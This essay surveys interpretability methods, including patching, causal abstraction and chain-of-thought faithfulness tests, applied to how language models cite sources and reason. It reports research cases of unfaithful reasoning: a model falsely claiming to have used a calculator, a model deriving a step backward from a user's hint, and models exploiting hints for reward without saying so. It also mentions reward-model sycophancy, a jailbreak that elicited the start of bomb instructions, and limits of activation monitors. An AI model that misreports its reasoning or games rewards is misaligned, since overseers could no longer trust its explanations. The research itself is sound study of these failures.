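The dot multiplies the two lists of numbers item by item and adds up the products. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, show that two ordinary runs and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of patching each connection in the model. Their method recovered known circuits better overall than one that used exact patching, but its individual estimates were poor. On one small model, they explained only 27 percent of the variation in the true effects and were, on average, about twice as large as those effects.

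The formula treats the model's output as changing in a straight line. *AtP* (2024) identifies two situations in which this hides an important component. In one, a head already gives nearly all its attention to one position, so the gradient is a poor guide to larger changes. In the other, a component's large positive and negative effects cancel out.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the errors of attribution patching on fourteen combinations of model and task. For the five most important components, the average error ranged from 7 to 69 percent of the spread of the true effects. They found that most of the error comes from how later layers respond to the change, not from the component under study. In one small model, attribution patching underestimated an attention head's effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th, although its true effect was the seventh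 largest.

The correction adds a second term, ½ δᵀHδ, where H describes how the gradient changes with the state. Applying it in five small steps on Llama-3.1-8B cut the error from 20 to 4 percent on a task about choosing the right name, but only from 53 to 49 percent on a task about completing facts. Questions with cited answers are more like completing facts, so researchers studying them should use attribution patching to draw up a shortlist and then check it with exact patches.

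### How one model decides to cite

van Dort and Heuss used exact patching to study how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct decides whether to add a citation. They adapted short factual questions from a collection called PopQA and gave the model one document at a time. For "What is the capital of Uganda?", the relevant document said that Kampala is the capital of Uganda. The distractor stated the same kind of fact about something else, in a sentence with the same number of tokens. The instructions told the model to use and cite a relevant document, and otherwise to answer from its own knowledge without a citation.

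The prompt also supplied the opening of the answer, "The capital of Uganda is", so the model only had to name the city and then start a citation or end the sentence. Van Dort and Heuss measured the logit of "[" minus the logit of the period, and used the same normalized score as in the tenant example. For the patching, they kept only examples that followed one sentence pattern and in which the logit of "[" was clearly higher than that of the period with the relevant document and clearly lower with the distractor.

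Van Dort and Heuss found no single component that makes the decision. In the first layer, an MLP block adds information to the word "Uganda" in the document, and this information then reaches "Uganda" in the question. Although the question is the same in both runs, copying the state at that word from one run to the other was enough to restore or break the citing behavior. They infer that the state marks the name as one that also appears in the document.

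Many heads and MLP blocks in layers 10 to 20 then contribute. Corrupting one head in layer 15 removed more than 60 percent of the citing behavior, but no single head restored much of it (scores were typically 0.1 to 0.3). We would expect this pattern if several conditions must all hold before the model cites. In later layers, other components raise "[" relative to the period. Because the measure compares only these two tokens, the researchers can't always tell whether a component promotes the citation or discourages the model from ending the sentence.

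They also expected a faithful citation to depend heavily on the model's representation of the answer at the moment it produces that answer. That representation was not among the most decisive states. Patches at the last token of the answer did have an effect in late layers, but some effect there was unavoidable because the model computes the next token from that position.

Van Dort and Heuss conclude from these results that the model cites largely by matching names, which fits the effect of planted words. But their distractors neither mention Uganda nor give its capital, and a model that checked whether a document supported the answer would also need to find "Uganda" in it first. We could separate the two explanations with a document that says Uganda exports coffee, which contains the name but doesn't support the answer, like the sentence about Heath Ledger playing the piano. Only a model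 that checks for support would come close to having the kind of state that Ye's theory requires.

Next, they tried to repair faulty citations by scaling the outputs of the components they had found. When the model had left out a citation, multiplying the outputs by 1.2 restored it in more than 90 percent of cases and hardly affected the answers. When the model had cited an irrelevant document, multiplying by 0.6 removed the citation in 9 of 13 cases. But across all the PopQA questions, increasing the outputs produced more correct citations with relevant documents and slightly more incorrect ones with distractors, which suggests that the components partly control how readily the model cites.

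They then applied the same scaling, without any further adjustment, to 6,808 questions from HotpotQA, which require information from several documents.

| HotpotQA result | Before | After | Scaling factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model cites all the required documents and no others | 0.1% | 2.4% | 1.2 |
| Citations and answer are both correct | 4 questions | 124 questions | 1.3 |

The second row shows a 31-fold improvement, but it still covers less than 2 percent of the questions. The count misses some near successes, such as answers containing the words "from Document 1". The share of correct answers also rose, from 55 to 64 percent. If the components only controlled the citation marker, turning them up should not have helped the model answer correctly. Some of them may also help it read the documents, or the scaling may have changed how it phrased its answers.

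Amplifying the right attention heads can add a citation to an answer that the model recalled from memory, so even a perfect repair of this kind would only have made the citations correct. Van Dort and Heuss acknowledge that they did not map how the model produces the answer, so they can't say how far that process overlaps with citing. They also studied only one model, and their patches show which locations matter but not the routes between them, which they would need path patching to find.

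They suggest mapping both processes and comparing them. One way would be to add a third document that names Entebbe as the capital of Uganda. Patching between the Kampala and Entebbe documents would find the states that carry the city into the answer, at least when the model follows the document. Patching between the Kampala document and the distractor would find the states that lead to the marker. If the two sets of states overlapped little, the marker would be poor evidence of where the city came from. A large overlap would be better evidence, but the same early match on "Uganda" could start both processes without making the citation depend on what the model read.

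## Telling a proper internal route from a deviant one

Patching one internal state at a time shows which locations in a model matter to an answer, but not how information travels between them. In the Kevlar case, where a passage triggers a model's memory of Stephanie Kwolek's birthplace, we need to know the route. The passage contains both her name and the words "New Kensington", and either could have led to the answer.

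### Two diagrams for one answer

We can draw each possibility as a causal diagram:

- reading: name and birthplace sentence → birthplace according to the passage → answer
- triggered recall: name → birthplace according to the weights → answer

Both diagrams start with the name, because a model that reads the birthplace also needs the name to find the right sentence. Deleting the passage therefore removes the answer in both, so it can't show which route the model used. Finding the passage's birthplace in the model's internal states wouldn't show this either, because the model might not use it to answer.

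Changing the passage to "Pittsburgh" distinguishes the two diagrams, but only by creating a conflict that wasn't in the original run. If we have access to the internal states, we can leave the passage unchanged and change a single arrow.

### Direct and indirect effects

Mediation analysis, a method from statistics, divides an effect according to its route. Suppose X affects Y partly through M, the mediator. Let Y(x, m) be the outcome when X has the value x and M has the value m, and let M(x) be the value that M takes when X is x. For a change in X from 0 to 1,

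total effect = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))

direct effect = Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))

indirect effect = Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))

We get the mixed terms in a network by activation patching. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) note in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that the two fields use the same intervention under different names.

For the Kevlar case, let X be 1 when the model gets the passage and 0 when it gets an unrelated page of the same length. The mediator is the recalled birthplace. We measure the logit of "New Kensington" minus the logit of "Pittsburgh", which is the model's guess without the passage. Consider two invented models, in which reading and recall are each 1 when they happen and 0 when they don't:

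- Model A: logit difference = −2 + 5 × reading + 1 × recall
- Model B: logit difference = −2 + 1 × reading + 5 × recall

| Run | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated page | −2 | −2 |
| Kevlar passage | 4 | 4 |
| Kevlar passage, with the recall state from the unrelated page | 3 | −1 |
| Unrelated page, with the recall state from the Kevlar passage | −1 | 3 |

The total effect of the passage is 6 in both models, so a deletion test can't distinguish them. But the direct effect is 5 in Model A and 1 in Model B, and the indirect effect is 1 in Model A and 5 in Model B. With recall blocked, Model A still favors "New Kensington" by 20 to 1, while Model B favors "Pittsburgh" by almost 3 to 1.

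The two effects add up to the total only because these models add their sources together. Suppose that in a third model either source alone is enough to raise the logit difference from −2 to 4. The direct and indirect effects are then 6 each, but the total is also 6, so we couldn't sensibly report that the answer came half from reading and half from recall.

### Patching one connection

In both diagrams, some internal state has to carry Kwolek's name from the passage to later parts of the model. Replacing that state disturbs both reading and recall. Path patching changes only what one later component receives. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) presents it as a precise way to state and test claims about where a behavior comes from, and as efficient enough to use on real models.

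To test the arrow from the name to recall, we could proceed as follows:

1. Run the model on the Kevlar passage and save the output of every component.
2. Run it on the same passage with a different inventor's name, and save those outputs too.
3. Choose a sender, such as the attention head that carries the name, and a receiver, such as an MLP block that helps to recall birthplaces.
4. Take the receiver's input from the first run, subtract the sender's old output and add its output from the second run. Compute what the receiver would now produce.
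5. Repeat the first run with only the receiver's output replaced, and measure the change in the answer.

The fourth step works because the residual stream is a running sum, so we can replace one component's contribution to the input of a single later component without changing what the others receive. The heads that read the passage still receive Kwolek's name and can still attend to the sentence about her. If the odds of "New Kensington" still fall sharply, the answer came mostly from recall.

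A model with a thousand components has up to half a million sender-receiver pairs, and a route may pass through several of them. Researchers therefore need a good guess about which connections matter before they begin testing.

### Testing a whole algorithm

Causal abstraction makes such guesses precise. We write down an algorithm the model might be following, match each of the algorithm's variables to part of the network, and check whether the algorithm and the network respond alike to interventions. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) identifies the central idea as having the same counterfactual behavior, so matching outputs on ordinary inputs isn't enough.

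For a cited answer, the algorithm might be "find the relation in the passage, then copy its object". This algorithm has two internal variables, the relation in the question and its object in the passage. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) explains that a network's inputs and outputs have an obvious interpretation, but researchers have to find by experiment which of its internal states correspond to the algorithm's internal variables.

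An interchange intervention then tests whether the model matches the algorithm. We run the model on two inputs, copy the state for one variable from the second run into the first, and compare the resulting answer with what the algorithm would give after the same swap. We can use an invented person, such as Ana Ruiz, so that the model has no facts about her to recall.

| Run | Passage | Question | Answer the algorithm predicts |
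|---|---|---|---|
| First | Ruiz was born in Lund and works in Turku | Where was she born? | Lund |
| Second | Ruiz was born in Oslo and works in Riga | Where does she work? | Riga |
| First, with the relation from the second | Lund and Turku | Where was she born? | Turku |
| First, with the object from the second | Lund and Turku | Where was she born? | Riga |

The third row is the most informative because "Turku" is not the answer in either ordinary run. A patch that only damaged the model, or only copied over the second run's finished answer, would be unlikely to produce it. Researchers repeat such swaps over many pairs of inputs and report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of answers that match the prediction.

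Triggered recall makes different predictions. Suppose we replace the state for Kwolek's name with the state for Wallace Carothers, the inventor of nylon, who was born in Burlington, Iowa. A model that recalls birthplaces should answer "Burlington", although the passage doesn't contain the word. A model that reads the birthplace from the passage should have no sentence about Carothers to copy.

### Anthropic's traces of four answers

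In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) carried out a swap of this kind on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". To trace the answer, they built a replacement model that approximates the original with 30 million "features", units that often stand for a recognizable concept. They drew a graph of how the active features affected one another, then tested the graph by changing features in the original model.

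The graph contained a route from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The prompt mentions neither California nor Sacramento, so the second step must have drawn on memory. The graph also contained connections from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas. Lindsey and colleagues found several parallel routes in almost every prompt they examined, so a diagram with only one route to the answer is usually incomplete.

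Three arithmetic problems show how differently a model can reach a written answer. In the first, the model needed the square root of 0.64, and the trace showed it computing the square root of 64. When the researchers changed the answer the user had suggested, the model still got 8 for that step.

In the second, the model needed the cosine of 23423, which it couldn't work out directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, though it had none, and the trace showed no sign of a calculation. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that it was probably guessing, but add that their method could have missed a computation, such as a guess informed by which cosine values are most common.

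The third problem used the same cosine, but the user claimed to have worked out by hand that the final answer was 4. The model gave the cosine as 0.8, which it was then going to multiply by 5. According to the trace, it got 0.8 by dividing the suggested answer by 5. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the model away from 0.8, and changing the user's suggestion changed the result to match.

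This last case is a problem for any test that examines only the final step. The written 0.8 leads to the final answer, since 0.8 times 5 is 4, and a different number might well have led to a different answer. But the 0.8 itself came from the wrong source, so the chain fails McCain's requirement that every step be properly based. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) found such hint-driven reasoning in several families of models, and could predict it from internal states before the model had written any of its reasoning.

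Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. Their method also takes the attention patterns as given, so the graphs couldn't show why the model attended to the user's suggestion. This is a serious gap for citations, because much of the difference between reading and recall lies in whether an attention head retrieves the birthplace from the passage, and why it attends there.

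### Switching between copying and recall

Researchers have tried to find the internal difference between copying from a passage and recalling from memory, then use it to switch a model from one to the other. Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson did this in *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) with three small models of one or two billion parameters. For each fact, they wrote two sentences containing the same wrong answer. For example, Elkhorn Ridge is in Antarctica, so they wrote one sentence placing it in the Americas and another about the Americas becoming a popular source of heirloom seeds.

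They averaged the models' internal states over 7,642 such pairs, drawn from 27 kinds of fact, and subtracted the average for the relevant sentences from the average for the irrelevant ones. This gave them a list of numbers they could add to a model's internal state at a chosen strength. A positive strength should push the model toward recall, and a negative one toward copying.

The main tests used questions that the model could answer either way. When Gemma2-2B read a false but authoritative sentence, it almost never gave the true answer. Adding the vector at a strength of 30 raised its share of true answers to 66 percent on one set of questions. Reversing the vector, at a strength of −3, made the model copy a wrong answer from an irrelevant sentence up to 34 percent of the time. For OLMo-2-1B, the smallest model, the two figures were only 25 and 15 percent.

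Farahani and colleagues conclude that copying is easier to induce than recall, even though the push toward recall succeeded about twice as often in Gemma2-2B. They base this on the strength and location of the intervention. Copying needed a tenth of the strength and they could trigger it at several positions in the prompt, whereas restoring recall worked only at the words of the false answer and tended to make the text less fluent.

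The experiment shows that something inside these models controls which source they follow when sources conflict. It gives weaker evidence that copying and recall have separate circuits, since one vector moved the model in both directions. The vector also may not represent relevance. In the published examples, the relevant sentence names Elkhorn Ridge and the irrelevant one doesn't, so the vector could reflect only whether the subject's name appears. Van Dort and Heuss's experiment on citing has the same weakness.

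The switch also doesn't show which source the model used when both support the same answer, because pushing the model toward recall would then leave its answer unchanged.

### Components that take over

Blocking a route can activate backup components. Researchers call this the Hydra effect. A model might normally answer from recall but read the birthplace in the passage when we block recall. We would see an unchanged answer and wrongly conclude that recall had contributed nothing.

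Suppose the logit difference starts at −2. Recall adds 5, and reading adds 0.5 when recall is working but 4.5 when recall is switched off, so the ordinary total is 3.5. If we switch off recall and let reading respond, the total falls by only 1, to 2.5. If we switch off recall but hold reading at 0.5, the total falls by 5, to −1.5. The drop of 5 measures what recall contributed to the original answer, while the drop of 1 measures the loss that remains after reading compensates.

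Holding the other route at its ordinary value follows the same principle as Halpern's revised definition of a cause, which lets us freeze other variables only at their actual values. It answers the objection well if we know which components might take over, but that is often hard to find out. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that models recall facts through several paths, and that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so researchers may at least be able to recognize the paths.

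The choice of what to hold fixed in an intervention can reverse its result. Lindsey and colleagues studied a prompt that tricked Claude 3.5 Haiku into starting to give instructions for a bomb, which the model broke off at the start of its second sentence. When they switched off the features for a new sentence, the model refused outright if they froze the attention patterns, but kept complying if they let the patterns respond.

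### Patches that create the route they seem to find

A patch can also open a route that the model wasn't using. Suppose that one layer's state consists of two numbers. The first is 2 when the passage gives the birthplace as New Kensington and −2 when it gives Pittsburgh, but no later component uses this number. The second comes from memory and determines the answer. It is 1, which represents New Kensington, whatever the passage contains, so the model doesn't use the passage to answer.

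The original run has the state (2, 1), and the run with the edited passage has (−2, 1). Copying the first number from the edited run into the original gives (−2, 1), and the model still answers "New Kensington". Copying the second changes nothing. But researchers often look for information along directions that combine many numbers. Suppose we patch along the diagonal, where both numbers rise and fall together. The difference between the two states is (−4, 0), and its component along the diagonal is (−2, −2). Adding this to (2, 1) gives (0, −1), and the model answers "Pittsburgh". This makes it look as if we had found the state through which the passage determines the answer.

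Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, use the term "parasite feature" for a combination of a direction that distinguishes the inputs and an unrelated direction that steers the output. In their thought experiment, a model with normal grammar seems to choose between "is" and "are" according to whether the subject is a man or a woman. They then used a standard search method, restricted to linear combinations, to find parasite features in real models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

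Makelov and colleagues had described a related illusion in 2024. In their version, the second direction is dormant, meaning it stays at zero on ordinary inputs and affects the output only when a patch activates it. Wu and colleagues replied that there is nothing inherently wrong with an intervention that uses directions the model normally ignores. That seems fair if the aim is to control the model, but it doesn't help show what an answer was based on, because a route that was inactive in the original run can't have produced the answer.

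In the small example, we can expose the illusion by patching the two numbers separately. Real states have thousands of dimensions, and the useful ones aren't labeled, but we can apply the same check to any direction a method proposes. We split the direction into the part that varies with the passage and the part that moves the answer, then test whether the first part has any effect alone. We can also run the same search for an absurd algorithm, such as the one in which gender determines "is" or "are". If the absurd algorithm scores as well as the one we believe in, the score is weak evidence.

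### Unnatural states and overly flexible mappings

Some interventions push a model far outside its normal range. Farahani and colleagues' vector made the models' text collapse at a strength of 100 in either direction. Even milder pushes can give misleading results. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that Anthropic had trained to recommend chocolate in recipes, and traced how it produced the one-word answer "Chocolate" for a soup. Features for pleasing the system that had graded its answers in training contributed only weakly, and a stronger route bypassed them. Yet pushing those features below zero changed the answer to "vegetables". Pushing a weak contribution far in the opposite direction has a larger effect than removing it, so the changed answer doesn't show that the weak route was the main one.

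Interchange interventions reduce this problem because they use only values that the model reaches on real inputs, but the combination of values may still be unnatural. If we put "Pittsburgh" into the reading state while recall still supplies "New Kensington", we recreate inside the model the conflict we wanted to keep out of the passage.

A deeper objection is that we can make almost any explanation of a network succeed if we may choose any mapping between the algorithm's variables and the network's states. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) treats an explanation as a circuit together with a mapping that interprets the circuit's states. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that for any network and any algorithm, some mapping makes the two match perfectly. This holds under fairly weak assumptions, mainly that different inputs produce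 different internal states and that those states can produce every possible output.

They also show that such mappings can be found in practice. Flexible mappings reached 100 percent interchange intervention accuracy in language models with random weights, on a task where the model has to work out which of two people receives something. These untrained models couldn't do the task, so the mapping itself had learned the algorithm.

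The usual reply is to allow only simple mappings, such as linear ones, which the proof doesn't cover. However, *Parasite Features* shows that linear mappings are not fully safe, and they miss any information that a network stores in a nonlinear form. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* offers no principled way to balance a mapping's accuracy against its complexity. It reports, though, that language models need less complex mappings as training progresses, so comparing a trained model with a random one gives some idea of how much of the match comes from the network rather than the mapping.

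In an older debate about the same problem, philosophers noted that if any mapping is allowed, even a rock's changing states can be interpreted as running a program. Geiger and colleagues recommend choosing a mapping by how well it generalizes and predicts. A mapping fitted to passages about birthplaces should also predict what happens with employers and founding dates, without further adjustment. This test would exclude a mapping that fits only its original examples, but a parasite feature could pass if the two directions it links also exist for the new facts.

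### The level at which a cause is direct

McCain requires that a reason be a direct cause of the belief, and we saw that no passage meets this condition if we list the residual stream after every layer. The result changes if we list the outputs of heads and MLP blocks instead. Because the final step reads the sum of all these outputs, a head in an early layer can affect the answer without going through any later component. In the Dallas example, the features for Texas promoted "Austin" both directly and through features for producing the word "Austin". Whether a state counts as a direct cause then depends on minor details of how the network is built, which are little evidence of whether the model has a good basis for its answer.

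Geiger and colleagues give an example of two small circuits with four on-off inputs. The first circuit checks whether inputs 1 and 2 match, checks whether inputs 3 and 4 match, and outputs whether the two results agree. The second circuit also checks whether inputs 1 and 2 match, but it computes the final result directly from all four inputs and passes that to the output, so its check on inputs 1 and 2 affects nothing.

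If we relabel the second circuit's states one for one, it becomes the first. Let a be the result of the check on inputs 1 and 2, and let f be the final result. We define a new variable b, which is 1 when a and f are equal and 0 otherwise. The output is then 1 exactly when a and b are equal, so a is now a direct cause of the output. Changing a while holding b fixed requires changing f too, but under the new labels this is a single intervention on a. Similarly, we could make a passage that the model read but didn't use into a direct cause of its answer just by choosing different variables.

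The directness condition therefore makes sense in a network only after we have chosen a level of description. The best choice seems to be the level of represented claims, where the variables are the birthplace according to the passage, the birthplace according to memory, and the answer. McCain doesn't count the neural events that connect two beliefs as intermediate causes, and we have no more reason to count a network's forty layers. The passage's claim is then a direct cause of the answer if changing it can change the answer while the recalled claim stays fixed. The Kevlar answer fails this test when the passage only triggers recall.

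We still have to find the claims inside the network. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that a network and an algorithm can agree under every corresponding intervention even if we don't know where the network represents each of the algorithm's variables. Constructive abstraction, a stricter standard, requires a separate set of the network's variables for each variable in the algorithm. If we considered only parts that the network computes separately, such as heads and MLP blocks, we would have a reason to reject the relabeled circuit, but we might miss a claim that the network spreads over many parts.

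By the last layers, "New Kensington" may have the same representation whether it came from the passage or from memory. A test of the route therefore has to use earlier layers, where the two sources are still distinct. But some models may combine the sources so early that they have no distinct states for "according to the passage" and "according to memory".

### How reliable the tools are now

Two leading interpretability teams have moved away from trying to reconstruct models in full. Google DeepMind's team announced this change in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. A year later, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team now puts more weight on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce. There has been more progress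 on tools that translate internal activity into text, and Anthropic uses monitors built on them in production, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary defense.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced one such tool, the natural language autoencoder. One language model describes an internal state in words, and a second tries to rebuild the state from the description. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding. It doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions, but the descriptions became more informative as training went on.

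If such a tool described a state as "recalling Kwolek's birthplace", this would be evidence about what the state contains, but the model might not be using that information. Because the second model turns words back into states, we could test this by changing the birthplace in the description, rebuilding the state, putting it back into the run and seeing whether the answer changes to match. The rebuilt state would differ from the original in other ways too, so we would first have to rebuild it from the unedited description and check that the answer stays the same.

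## Written reasoning as the stated ground

Reading or editing a model's internal states requires its weights, which most users don't have. Many models write out their reasoning step by step before they answer, and users can often read this text, which researchers call the chain of thought. A reader may treat it as the ground of the answer, as she would a cited passage.

Unlike a retrieved passage, a chain of thought is written by the model in response to the question. An answer could follow from the chain even though the chain leaves out whatever led the model to write it that way. In hint tests, researchers plant an influence in the prompt and check whether the chain mentions it. In intervention tests, they change the chain and check whether the answer changes. Outside researchers mostly use models with public weights, partly because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish their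 reasoning models' raw chains, as Quanta Magazine reports.

### Hints in the prompt

Turpin and colleagues introduced hint tests in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, the correct option in a set of multiple-choice questions was always in the same position, such as (B). *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose the option in that position even when it was wrong, and that accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent. The chains of thought never mentioned the pattern and gave other reasons for the choice.

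Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied the test to models trained to reason at length, using six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that paper's main results. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39 percent of the time. When reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

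Young then tested 12 open-weight models on 498 exam questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints that pointed to the same wrong answer. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to that answer. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each chain of thought relied on the hint to reach its answer, and found that 69.7 percent did. The rate ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. For DeepSeek-R1 it was 74.8 percent, nearly twice Anthropic's figure. To explain the difference, Young suggests that the hints were more explicit, the standard for acknowledgment was looser, and the model may have changed in the meantime.

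The rates also depend on who or what reads the chains. Young's other classifier searched for keywords and passed only the unclear cases to a panel of three models.

| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model had given this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
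| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorized access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Almost every chain mentioned the professor, but Claude Sonnet 4 classified only about half as relying on the professor's opinion. The rest presumably mentioned the hint but argued for the answer on other grounds. In the metadata row, more chains were classified as relying on the hint than as mentioning it, so the two classifiers must also disagree for other reasons.

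Someone who sees only the final answer is much less likely to learn about the hint. By a rough keyword count, 87.5 percent of the chains mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6 percent of the visible answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 and 0 percent. In an analysis of the same questions and models, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that the chain mentioned the hint and the answer did not in 55.4 percent of 10,506 cases.

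A switch to the hinted answer doesn't prove that the hint's content caused it. Any added text can change a close decision, as in the painkiller case, and with four options some switches will be to the hinted one by chance. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using open-ended questions that the model answers correctly without the hint, so the model is unlikely to give the hinted wrong answer by chance.

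The newest large test examined influences that reach a model through its tools, as retrieved documents often do. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open-weight models questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with evidence of the user's politics. They counted how often the models stated in their chain of thought a decision to tailor the answer to the user. All 15 models did this less often when the evidence came from a tool than when the same text was in the user's message. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The models also stated such a decision less often when they had to infer the user's views from raw emails or browsing history than when they received a summary. Telling the models that someone would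 monitor their reasoning changed the gap between tool and message by at most 7 points.

Some of these answers may not have depended on the user's views. Each question had two sides, and the evidence favored each side equally often, so a model that ignored the evidence and picked a side would match it about half the time. The actual match rate was between 43 and 58 percent in every condition. Gema and colleagues counted only cases in which the model had not picked a side without the evidence. This helps, but the added text could prompt a model to pick a side without determining which one.

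### Cutting and corrupting the chain

A chain can mention every influence and still have no effect on the answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduced several ways to test for this, using a model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions:

- cut the chain short and ask for the answer immediately;
- insert a mistake and let the model write the rest of the chain again;
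- reword the chain without changing its meaning;
- replace the chain with dots.

In one question, 30 percent of an imaginary people own a television and 24 percent of those own at least four. The original chain multiplied the two and got 7.2 percent, which was one of the options. When the researchers changed 24 to 20 in the chain, the model continued from the altered line, got 6 percent and chose a different option, so its answer here depended on the number in the chain.

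The chain changed the answer less than 10 percent of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60 percent of the time on algebra problems. The model scored 96 percent on the easiest science questions with or without a chain, while on the algebra problems a chain raised its score from 28 to 43 percent. This suggests that a model relies on its chain when it needs it to answer correctly. The results for model size are consistent with this, since a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion one on seven of the eight sets. But the explanation doesn't fit a set of logic questions, where the chain raised accuracy by only one percentage point and cutting it short still changed more answers than on any set except algebra.

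Later work mostly supports the link between task difficulty and faithful reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that chains of thought tend to be faithful when they are necessary for good performance, and that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent association between whether an answer was correct and whether its chain was faithful.

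An unchanged answer is hard to interpret, for the same reason as when we delete a passage whose content the model can supply without it. If a model can answer after two steps of a five-step chain, it didn't need the other three, but it may have used them when they were there. The mistake test has a different weakness. Because the model writes the rest of the chain itself, it may correct the mistake and reach the same answer. The test then counts the unchanged answer as a sign that the model ignored its reasoning, even though the model had to process the altered step to correct it.

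### Scoring single steps

Quanta Magazine reported in July 2026 that between 30 and 60 percent of the steps in some models' chains had minimal causal effect on their answers to math questions. The figures come from Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, a paper from Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, whose current version covers newer models. It gives every step a "true-thinking score". To compute the score, Zhao and colleagues slightly change the numbers in a step, ask for the final answer right after that step, and measure how much the probability of the model's original answer changes. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in all the earlier steps changed too:

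score = ½ × (size of the effect with earlier steps intact + size of the effect with earlier steps changed)

Suppose a model works out that the perimeter of a triangle is 30 centimeters and then checks the sum. The table gives invented probabilities of answering "30" for a model that uses its check and for one that ignores it.

| Earlier steps | Check | Model that uses the check | Model that ignores it |
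|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Intact | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Intact | Changed | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Changed | Intact | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| Changed | Changed | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The two models score ½ × (0.01 + 0.60) = 0.305 and 0. With the earlier steps intact, the check has little effect on either model's answer, because those steps already contain the sum. Changing the earlier steps reveals the difference between the models. The score therefore handles one kind of overdetermination that a plain deletion test misses, in which a step repeats what an earlier one established.

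Zhao and colleagues call a reasoning step decorative if its score is 0.005 or less. On a standard set of competition problems, nearly 60 percent of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative by this measure, compared with about 35 percent of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30 percent of Nemotron3-Super-120B's.

I think many of these steps probably did matter. The method has the model give its final answer immediately after each step, so a step that affects the answer only through later ones can score close to zero. Suppose the triangle is the base of a prism and the model needs ten steps to find the surface area. After the step that gives the longest side as 13, the model may still be unable to guess the result, so the right answer has a probability of perhaps 0.020 if the step gives 13 and 0.018 if it gives 14. The step would score very low, even though every later step uses the 13. Zhao and colleagues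 do find that later steps score higher on average.

They also removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps from finished chains and found that accuracy barely fell. The remaining text was therefore enough to give the answer, but it already contained the results of the deleted steps. For example, if we delete "the longest side is 13", a later line still reads "5 + 12 + 13 = 30". ContextCite has the same problem with a person's age when the birth year stays in the response. To find out whether the model needed the deleted step, we would have to let it write the later steps again.

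The evidence is better for self-checks at the end of a chain. In some cases where the researchers had introduced errors into the earlier steps, the check was correct but the model still gave the wrong answer. Those checks seem "decorative", since no later step could have passed on their effect. Adding a vector to the model's internal states while it processed the check made it give the right answer in up to 51 percent of such cases, so the model could evidently have used the check.

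Redundancy can also make a step look unused when the model was relying on it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that still answers 12 after researchers delete "144 = 12 × 12" from its calculation of √144. The paper's first version concluded that the model had not been relying on the written step. But both versions also mention the Hydra effect, in which another internal route takes over when one is disrupted. If that happened here, the model may have been relying on the step until researchers deleted it.

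### Steps that help whatever they say

Removing a chain of thought can also lower a model's accuracy for reasons unrelated to the chain's content. Each additional token gives the model another round of computation before it answers. According to Quanta Magazine, researchers at New York University showed in 2024 that strings of dots could work in place of a readable chain. In 2025, Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University replaced correct reasoning with incorrect or irrelevant text, and performance on a formal reasoning task didn't suffer. Kambhampati compares chains to mumbling to jog one's memory, where the words barely matter.

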